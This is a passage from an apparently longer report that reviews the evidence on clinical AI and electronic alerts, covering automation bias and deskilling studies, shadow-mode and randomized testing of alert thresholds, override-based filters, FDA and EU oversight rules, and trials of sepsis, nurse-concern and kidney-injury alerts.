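MASAI tested the whole system, so it can't show whether a low score made the single reader less careful. That would matter because, as Norwegian data show, a low score and a radiologist who sees nothing are not two independent reasons for reassurance. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 study of past examinations, the AI system gave its lowest score to 26 of 1,254 cancers. Of those 26, 23 were interval cancers, which the two radiologists had also missed or could not have seen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, from 2026,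 compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those radiologists had found at screening, but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers.

### Do clinicians lose skill after using AI?

Clinicians who rely on software may also become worse at searching without it, which would matter most when the system is down. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI to mark polyps in late 2021. After that, the centers used AI or not depending on the examination date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

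The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Detection fell most at the centers that had found the most adenomas, as it would if their earlier figures had been high partly by chance. Advanced adenomas were about equally common in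 both periods. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the trial's randomization covered every patient who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period.

Colonoscopies with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that randomized trials of AI overstate its benefit, because the doctors in the control group may have lost skill. But a change in the patients could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

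A Norwegian trial gives the idea less support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
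|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. The results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though the two studies measured different outcomes. The trial had no control group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), contrasts with the Polish one. It compared six endoscopists and reported better later results for those who had trained with AI.

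Zhou also cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the screen when software was marking polyps. Automation bias during use could explain this without any lasting loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, draw the same distinction. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

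### Making silence easier to interpret

A visible "checked" mark, such as the "normal" label in PRAIM or the green tick in AI Consult, shows the clinician that the system checked this patient. PRAIM is the best evidence that such a mark can work in routine care, since radiologists read the labeled examinations faster while overall detection rose. However, the rise probably came mostly from the safety net, and the X-ray experiment shows how much harm a wrong "Normal" can do. The mark therefore needs a much lower cutoff than the alert. Among the 1,000 invented patients used to illustrate calibration, the 300 with a 2% risk fall below the 3% alert threshold, but that doesn't justify marking them clear. PRAIM used separate cutoffs for the "normal" label and the alert, and left examinations between them unlabeled.

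A message that the software cannot assess a patient addresses the opposite error, which is taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The most direct support comes from the prescribing experiment, in which students who knew that nothing was checking their orders missed 49% of the errors, compared with 78% when the software was on and failed to warn them. The message therefore only restores a clinician's normal level of care. The students got it for a whole case, but an assistant would have to give it for particular patients and problems, such as a drug interaction it could not judge because nobody had measured the patient's potassium. A deferral method could choose those cases, but if the message appears on most records, clinicians will probably learn to skip it, as they do with other alerts.

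A list of what the software looked for would help with problems that no rule covers. In Erlangen, where the hospital had switched off 12 of the 19 checking modules, a doctor would need to know that silence on those 12 subjects didn't mean the software had checked them. The evidence for lists is weak. Lyell and colleagues didn't tell students which errors the software checked for, so their experiment can't show whether a list would have helped. The closest test is the X-ray study, in which the box showed radiologists where the software had found something but not what it had looked for.

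Auditing cases in which the assistant stayed silent shows how often it should have spoken up. Reviewing a random sample works when misses are fairly common. At the county hospitals' rate, 500 visits without a sepsis alert would include about 12 patients with sepsis. Random sampling is impractical when misses are very rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found only one cancer in every 5,800 examinations labeled normal. Screening programs instead wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, as MASAI did. This takes two years.

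A faster approach is to recheck the cleared patients whose cancers seem most likely to have been missed. MRI finds more tumors than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to pick out high-risk women whose mammograms had been read as normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall 2026) reports that, among the selected women, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI than in those who did not. This is the strongest evidence for any of the four remedies, and it comes from giving patients another test rather than changing what the clinician sees on the screen.

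## Testing and adjusting the threshold in use

A hospital can start looking for missed cases before it shows clinicians any alerts. In shadow mode, the software scores live patients and only logs the alerts it would have raised. Most thresholds begin as estimates from old records, and shadow mode lets the hospital check those estimates against current patients.

### Shadow mode

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when its developers ran it silently on new patients. These patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Changing the threshold would not have helped the original model much, because it was ranking the new patients more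 or less at random.

For each score, the log needs to record the time, the model version and the data the model had at the time. Staff often enter observations late, so a log reconstructed afterwards would include data the model didn't have when it produced the score. The hospital can then count how many alerts per shift each candidate threshold would have produced, with any snooze rule applied, and compare that with the number staff can answer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that ran its software this way first and used the results to choose the settings.

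Estimating misses takes more work, because reviewers have to check unflagged patients. If they check 300 at random and find no missed case, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 400 missed cases among 40,000 unflagged patients. Reviewing patients who scored just below the threshold shows only what a slightly lower threshold would have caught.

Shadow mode also gives the best measure of novelty. Because clinicians don't see the alerts, the time between the software's first alert and the clinician's first relevant order is a true lead time.

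Shadow mode can't show how clinicians would respond to alerts, and the right threshold depends on their response. In the worked example, the threshold was 3% if clinicians acted on half of true alerts and 14% if they acted on a tenth. These silent trials also have no agreed standard, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that their methods vary widely.

### Randomizing alerts

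To measure the response to an alert, a hospital needs to compare patients or clinicians who get it with similar ones who don't. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes this comparison inside the health record. Programmers at the University of California, San Francisco built the software, and UCLA Health installed it and ran a first trial using about 340 hours of staff time.

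The trial tested a pop-up about HbA1c, a blood test of average glucose over the past few months. Repeating the test within 30 days is rarely useful. When a clinician started to order a repeat for an inpatient, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to the pop-up or to no alert. The pop-up showed the earlier result, or that it was pending, and removed the new order unless the clinician chose to keep it.

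Over three months in 2025, clinicians signed 18 repeat orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10%) and 104 for the 161 patients in the control group (65%). Clinicians abandoned about 35% of orders even without an alert, so the alert's effect was about 54 percentage points, which is the response rate to use in the decision rule. Without the control group, the hospital would have credited the alert with stopping 90% of the orders.

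The trial measured orders, so it can't show whether any patient needed a test that the alert discouraged. The alert was also new and rare, and clinicians might pay it less attention after a year.

Sarkisian and colleagues randomized patients, so a clinician could see the alert for one patient and remember it when treating a control patient. They expected this to be uncommon, and only 25 of 249 clinicians saw patients in both groups. Any carryover would have made the alert look less effective than it was. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, which tested alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records, randomized clinicians instead. The software generated and logged alerts for the control clinicians without displaying them. Randomizing clinicians is better for studying alert fatigue, because an extra alert about one patient can affect how the clinician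 responds to the next.

NYU Langone Health in New York routinely runs such tests to improve its alerts. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach, which borrows the rapid comparisons that web companies use to choose between page designs. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports tests of a reminder to order flu vaccines for inpatients. Rewriting the message barely changed how often it appeared, which a hospital that didn't measure the effect might have missed. The team then removed the dismiss button and suppressed the alert in areas where staff perform procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and vaccination orders did not fall.

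A hospital can use the same method to compare two thresholds. If they are 3% and 10%, only patients who score between them are treated differently, so the hospital needs to randomize only those patients. Suppose 2,000 patients fall in that range and 5% of them have the condition, which gives 50 true cases in each group. If the alert raises the share who get prompt treatment from 50% to 80%, the trial will probably detect it. If it lowers deaths from 10% to 8%, there will be about five deaths in one group and four in the other, too few to show an effect. A single hospital can therefore learn how clinicians respond to a threshold much more easily than whether the threshold saves lives. A hospital that can't randomize patients or clinicians can use a stepped-wedge design, as the Dutch intensive care trial did.

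### What to monitor

The raw override rate is the easiest figure to collect and one of the most misleading. In the UCLA trial, clinicians dismissed the pop-up 34 times by clicking "lab still needed", but in 16 of those cases nobody signed the order. Counting clicks gave an override rate of 20%, about twice the share of patients whose repeat order was signed.

The override rate can also fail to show that an alert has started firing more often. At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues screened about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023 and found that 11 of them caused nearly half of all overrides. Plots of daily counts showed that eight of the 11 fired at a steady rate and the other three had started firing much more often. The average override rate was almost the same for both groups, at 95.0% for the steady alerts and 95.3% for the rising ones.

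One of the three alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. It began as a list for infection-control staff and was later changed to interrupt nurses and other clinicians. In April 2023 it surged, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. A technical group found no error in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that the likely cause was a change in masking rules, combined with many nurses at the site being new and thinking that checking isolation rules was someone else's job. Mayo had ended universal masking around that time and now required masks only around high-risk patients. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff.

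The hospital could not have explained this from its alert dashboard or its panel of more than thirty experts, who did not recognize the alert. The panel was more useful for the eight steady alerts, which it reviewed in a single session. The program has no results on patient outcomes or on whether the redesigned alert worked better. Because it ranked alerts by overrides, it was unlikely to find an alert that had wrongly stopped firing.

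Three other measures are more informative than the override rate, though all of them cost more.

- The appropriate response rate separates correct dismissals from careless ones.
- Time to action runs from the moment the score crosses the threshold to the first relevant order or treatment. It should include patients whose clinicians never acted, since leaving them out makes a widely ignored alert look fast.
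- A regular review of silent cases, like the one in shadow mode, shows whether misses are rising after a change in patients, software or threshold.

AI Consult's "left in red" rate is another attempt to measure what happened after an alert instead of which button someone pressed. It tracks how often clinicians leave the tool's most serious warnings unresolved.

### Filters that learn from overrides

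Hospitals have millions of logged alerts, each marked accepted or overridden, that can be used to train a model to predict overrides. The model uses facts about the alert, the patient and sometimes the clinician to estimate the probability of an override. The software then hides alerts whose probability is above some cutoff, such as 95%.

In the Alabama allergy data, the simplest filter would hide an alert if the patient had received the drug before. By Masud and colleagues' counts, that would have removed 70% of all alerts, but also 718 of the 1,074 (67%) that clinicians accepted. Hiding 70% of the alerts at random would have removed nearly the same share of the accepted ones. Past use of a drug may be a poor guide to which alerts matter, or clinicians' rare acceptances may have been close to random and so a poor measure of which alerts mattered. It isn't possible to tell which from the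 log, so it is hard to count how many useful alerts the filter would remove. The log is also poor training data for a filter, because a model that predicted an override every time would be right 98.9% of the time.

The problem is worse when clinicians are tired of alerts. Suppose a hospital has two kinds of alert. Rested clinicians act on every important one and no others, while tired clinicians act on a fifth of the important ones.

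| Alert | Number | Important | Override rate, rested | Override rate, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too high for the kidneys | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| Duplicate vitamin order | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With a 95% cutoff, a filter trained on the rested clinicians hides the vitamin alerts, which halves the volume and loses 5 of 105 important alerts. A filter trained on the tired clinicians hides both kinds and loses all 105, because it has learned from the fatigue it was meant to relieve. This filter will not correct itself, because clinicians can't respond to hidden alerts, so the log will never contain evidence that the filter is wrong.

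Several safeguards can be inferred from how the filter fails, but a hospital would need to test them as it would any other change. The hospital can train the filter on reviewers' judgments of whether an override was appropriate, although that limits the training data to what people have time to review. It can keep a list of dangerous problems that no filter may hide. It can first run the filter in shadow mode, marking the alerts it would hide while clinicians still see them. It can also keep showing a random 5% of the alerts the filter would hide. In the example, that would be 50 kidney alerts, five of them important. Tired clinicians would still ignore four of those five, so the sample would be useful only if someone checked all 50 patients' charts.

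### When alerts change the data

Recalibration, which means adjusting the scores to match observed outcomes, has a similar problem. Suppose a model that predicts deterioration gives 100 patients each month a score of 20%, and 20 of them would deteriorate without alerts. When the hospital turns on the alerts, nurses act on half of the true ones, and early care prevents 80% of the deteriorations in those cases, so only 12 patients deteriorate.

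The more deteriorations an alert helps prevent, the more the model appears to overestimate risk. An analyst who sees that 12% of patients deteriorated when the model predicted 20% concludes that the scores are too high. If the hospital scales them down and its alert threshold is 15%, these patients no longer trigger an alert, and the deterioration rate returns to 20%. The next recalibration raises the scores, and the cycle repeats.

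The model can also look more accurate than it is if a sepsis alert prompts the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

The most direct solution is to keep withholding a random share of alerts and recalibrate only on those patients. If the hospital withholds 100 alerts and 20 of the patients deteriorate, the true risk could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which barely rules out the misleading 12%. Withholding 400 narrows the range to about 16% to 24%, but about 32 patients deteriorate who would not have if the alert had been shown. That may be acceptable while the alert's benefit is still in doubt, but it is hard to defend once a trial has shown that the alert prevents serious harm.

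Two other sources of data are easier to collect and avoid that harm. Alerts can't affect outcomes recorded in shadow mode, when clinicians don't see them, but these data go out of date as patients and treatments change. Patients who scored just below the threshold also received no alert, so their outcomes can be used to check whether the scores are accurate near the cutoff, though not above it.

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a clinical model as an intervention, by its effect on patients. It recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records what would have happened under a different policy. Off-policy evaluation requires comparable patients who were treated differently. If every patient above the threshold got an alert, the records contain no such comparison, so a small amount of randomization early on makes later recalibration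 much easier.

### Who may change a threshold

A threshold change can double the number of alerts or stop alerts for a whole group of patients, so it should be reviewed as carefully as a new alert. The team that requested the alert shouldn't decide alone, since extra alerts can make clinicians pay less attention to other teams' alerts. At Mayo, a subcommittee on decision support approves new interruptive alerts, and the people who requested one report on its value within three months. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that responsibility became unclear after that report. They recommend that each alert have a named owner for as long as it runs, and that a clinician from the affected practice help monitor it.

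The owner may not be free to turn an alert off. About half of the interruptions in Al Wahsh and colleagues' analysis involved regulatory or compliance requirements, and the panel explained that rules required several of the most overridden alerts. The hospital can change the timing or recipient of these required alerts more easily than their number.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do any of this.

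### US rules: time-critical alerts and risk scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where it draws the line. The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets a 2016 law that is. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6. Software for health professionals is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

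- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or published guidelines.
- It supports the professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

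Time-critical alerts fail the last criterion because a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because no prompt appeared. The table gives some of its examples.

| Software function | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warns of a drug interaction or allergy | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
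| Warns that a test order is redundant | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician | Device |
| Detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts a clinician | Device |

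The UCLA alert about repeat HbA1c tests resembles the second row, and hospital early-warning software resembles the last two. Whether software is regulated depends on its purpose, so raising a sepsis threshold until nearly every alert is true would not exempt it. If an assistant covers many problems, the FDA may assess its sepsis warnings as a device but not its vaccine reminders.

Under the January changes, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The law firm Cooley cautions in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the guidance doesn't permit risk scores in every case. The FDA also removed most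 of the wording under which time-critical software failed the third criterion, but such software still fails the fourth, so the change makes little practical difference.

The guidance does not set rules about who in a hospital may adjust a threshold. A hospital using a regulated alert should at least find out which thresholds the manufacturer tested before choosing one outside that range.

### EU rules: human oversight

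In the European Union, software that qualifies as a medical device must meet the device regulations, and the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as most do.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's requirements for human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. An AI system that blocked orders and gave nobody a way around the block would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The manufacturer must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the hospital to carry out, which could include a procedure for changing thresholds.

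Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the students in the prescribing experiment relied on the software even though they knew its alerts were occasionally wrong. The Article also refers to over-reliance on a system's output, but it is unclear whether the absence of an alert counts as output. The FDA's definition explicitly covers that case.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed several deadlines in the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

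The requirements could change again before August 2028. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device regulations in December 2026. Manufacturers therefore don't yet know how much of Article 14 will apply to their alerts.

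## Hospital warning systems: do the alerts help patients?

A hospital warning system helps a patient only if a high score triggers an alert, the alert reaches someone, that person changes the patient's care, and the change improves the outcome. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients are going to get dangerously worse. The software flags 24 of them, staff treat 12 of those sooner, and earlier treatment saves one in six, so the system prevents two deaths. A model that flagged 36 of the 40 would prevent three if staff still treated half of the flagged patients sooner. Staff could also prevent three by acting on 18 of the original 24. If earlier treatment doesn't help, the system prevents no deaths, however accurate the model is.

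Accuracy studies don't show whether alerts help patients. Common early-warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of deteriorations, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, but a score that misses many cases could still save lives if staff respond well to its alerts. Measuring that benefit requires comparing patients with and without the alerts, and the studies that have done so vary in the strength of their designs.

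### Sepsis alerts on Saudi wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on SCREEN, the largest randomized trial of sepsis alerts on ordinary wards. It covered 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software used a very simple score, raising an alert when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. The hospitals trained these staff and expected them to acknowledge the alert, document their response and act if necessary, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research.

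SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, like the Dutch trial of drug alerts. All 45 wards began with silent alerts, and every two months another five, in random order, switched to visible ones. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, nurses on wards with visible alerts acknowledged them for 73% of flagged patients. The visible alerts changed care for a minority of flagged patients. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of flagged patients on those wards had received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% on wards with silent alerts, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%.

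Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on screened wards and 3.1% of other patients died in the hospital within 90 days. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (plausible range 7% to 23%).

These results are consistent because most screened patients came later in the trial. Suppose that without screening, 3% of patients would die in the first half of a trial and 4% in the second, when a pandemic has filled the wards. A fifth of patients are screened in the first half and four-fifths in the second. If screening cuts each screened patient's risk of death by 15%, 3.23% of screened patients and 3.20% of unscreened patients die over the whole trial, so the benefit doesn't show in the raw death rates.

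The patients in SCREEN did change in this way. At admission, 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients, and more of the screened patients had weakened immune systems. The adjustment was therefore necessary, but the result depends on how well the statistical model captured the change. The researchers also had to leave out data from some wards for the periods when they became intensive care units during COVID-19 surges.

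Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* dismisses the benefit as minuscule, largely because the raw death rates hardly differ. Comparing those rates isn't a fair test of a stepped-wedge trial. The essay also uses them to calculate that screening 1,000 patients prevents one death, although in the raw data deaths were slightly less common without screening.

The size of the adjusted effect is a better reason for doubt. If screening cut deaths by 15%, it prevented about 165 on the screened wards, where only 4,299 patients triggered an alert. Judging by the rates on the other wards, the alerts led to fluids within 12 hours for about 330 more of these patients and to new antibiotics at some point in the stay for about 370 more. That is about one death prevented for every two extra patients treated, which is more than fluids and antibiotics can plausibly do.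 Some patients would also have received the same treatment sooner, and nurses may have watched flagged patients more closely, so some benefit is believable, but a 15% reduction in deaths probably isn't.

There were also signs of harm. With screening, the adjusted odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher, and the odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were 20% higher. However, fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. The trial counted anyone who left the hospital alive as a survivor, so it can't show whether screening prevented deaths or whether some patients died after discharge instead.

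### A score built from nurses' concern

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. They check the patient more often and add comments to the record, but other staff rarely read those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A system called CONCERN turns the pattern of nurses' record-keeping into a risk score. The score is updated hourly and the whole care team can see it, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

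The CONCERN trial randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions over a year. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the CONCERN score and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays.

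CONCERN is less vulnerable than SCREEN to changes over time because units with and without the score ran side by side, so a pandemic or a change in practice would have affected both groups. Its main weakness is that it randomized units, whose death rates can differ a great deal. With only 74 units, chance can put more of the high-risk ones in one group. The raw death rates imply a 42% reduction, but the adjusted figure is 35.6%, which suggests that the groups were somewhat uneven.

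CONCERN also differs from most alerts because it informs the doctor of a worry that a nurse already has, while a sepsis alert often repeats what the doctor already suspects. This could explain how it had a large benefit without prescribing a treatment. But the trial compared having the whole system with not having it, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from the conversations it prompted. In an enthusiastic commentary for JournalFeed, Liu would increase a hospital's intensive care capacity before introducing such a system, presumably because earlier warnings can send more patients there.

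### Kidney alerts: accurate, but no benefit

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no obvious symptoms, but it raises the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. Software can detect it by checking blood tests for the defining rise in creatinine, which is 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or an increase to 1.5 times the lowest level of the past week. These alerts are almost always correct, so studying them can show whether accurate alerts help patients.

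Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 inpatients identified as having the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Because of laboratory errors, 11 of them turned out never to have had it. For half the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the chart. It linked to a set of tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. A clinician who responded to it didn't see it again for 48 hours. For the other half, the software only logged the alerts.

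Clinicians noticed the pop-up. They ordered a fluid drip within a day for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%, respectively. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

Results differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients with an alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 without one (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance. The death rate without alerts at the non-teaching hospitals was the same as in the two years before the trial, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low.

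Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, other drugs, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more important problems or prompted them to do something unnecessary.

Chance is a more likely explanation than the researchers allow. They planned to compare hospitals, but they split them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. About 26 more patients with alerts died than expected. If the pop-up changed fluid orders at these hospitals as much as it did overall, only about 14 more patients there received a drip. It is hard to see how such small changes in care could cause so many deaths. Still, the pop-up had no measurable benefit to justify even a modest chance of harm, so Wilson and colleagues are right to argue against alerts of this kind.

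The trial also shows how a hospital could miss such harm. The ethics boards waived consent because they thought the alert posed minimal risk. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but never separately for each hospital.

The pop-up may have shown no benefit because it went only to prescribers and, as Wilson and colleagues point out, left out nurses and pharmacists. But their earlier trial at a single hospital paged both a doctor and a pharmacist about each of 1,201 patients. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, it changed neither the patients' care nor their outcomes.

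Another possibility is that staff needed clearer instructions. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a hospital in Nanjing, China. The software messaged clinicians' mobile phones up to three times per patient, advising them to stabilize the patient's circulation, stop unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys and adjust drug doses. The message also gave a kidney specialist's phone number.

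| Patients at the Nanjing hospital | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Received new fluids within two days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Had a urine test within two days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Received an NSAID (a painkiller that can harm the kidneys) within three days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Started dialysis in the hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Died in the hospital | 19.9% | 17.7% |

The first three differences are much too large to be due to chance, but the last two could be. Kidney function was no better either. The alerts were correct and the clinicians followed the message, so the most likely problem is the treatment. Wilson and colleagues say that no strategy has been proven to limit this kind of injury. B in the decision rule is close to zero, and a better model or a more responsive doctor cannot make up for that.

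Non-randomized studies have found better results for the same alerts. Li and colleagues counted ten, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomized trials found little benefit and possible harm. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a non-randomized study, found fewer deaths and suggested that alerts work when they come with recommended actions. The Nanjing message also came with recommended actions but didn't reduce deaths. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

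### Why answered alerts look better than ignored ones

TREWS is a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes its main result, from 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did. TREWS is often cited as proof that alerts save lives, but all these patients had an alert, so the result does not compare alerts with no alerts, and the study did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed.

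This kind of comparison can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half are clear cases, with fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other half are puzzling, perhaps because they have several illnesses, and 20% of them die. Suppose also that confirming the alert quickly doesn't affect anyone's survival. Clinicians confirm it within three hours for 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the puzzling ones.

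- Of the 600 patients with a fast answer, 400 are clear cases and 200 puzzling, so 80 die (13.3%).
- Of the 400 without one, 100 are clear cases and 300 puzzling, so 70 die (17.5%).

The alert appears to cut deaths by about four percentage points, more than the TREWS result. Adjusting for age, vital signs and test results removes this error only if the record shows which cases were puzzling, and a doctor's uncertainty often isn't recorded. The bias can also make fast answers seem harmful, if clinicians answer first for the patients who look sickest.

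A fairer comparison is between all patients who triggered an alert, whether or not clinicians responded, and similar patients whose alerts were not shown. SCREEN and the kidney trials made this kind of comparison, so they rightly counted ignored alerts against the system.

Comparing all patients before and after a hospital turns on its alerts also avoids the problem. The University of California San Diego did this with COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerted nurses in two emergency departments from late 2022, and estimated that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. But a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

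The accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model varies widely between hospitals. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers one health system where the model's score became visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of 14,254 inpatients died. Models trained on 86,884 earlier stays predicted that 1.82% would have died without the visible score.

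The difference comes to about 87 deaths. If sepsis was as common as at the Boston hospitals, only about 470 of those patients had it, so the score would have had to save nearly one in five of them. Long stays also fell, and antibiotic use across all inpatients was 44% instead of the predicted 47%. These broad improvements suggest that the predictions were too pessimistic for these months, or that the patients or their care had changed in other ways. The live period ended on December 26, so it missed most of the winter, which the earlier period included. The study is weak evidence that the model saved lives.

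### Sending alerts to a response team

A rapid response team is a small group of staff, often from intensive care, who come to the bedside when a patient on a ward gets worse. Usually someone on the ward has to call them. At 11 New Jersey hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health, software now notifies the team directly when a patient reaches the highest risk category on the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic's software recalculates this score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) describes a study of the index published in *NEJM AI*.

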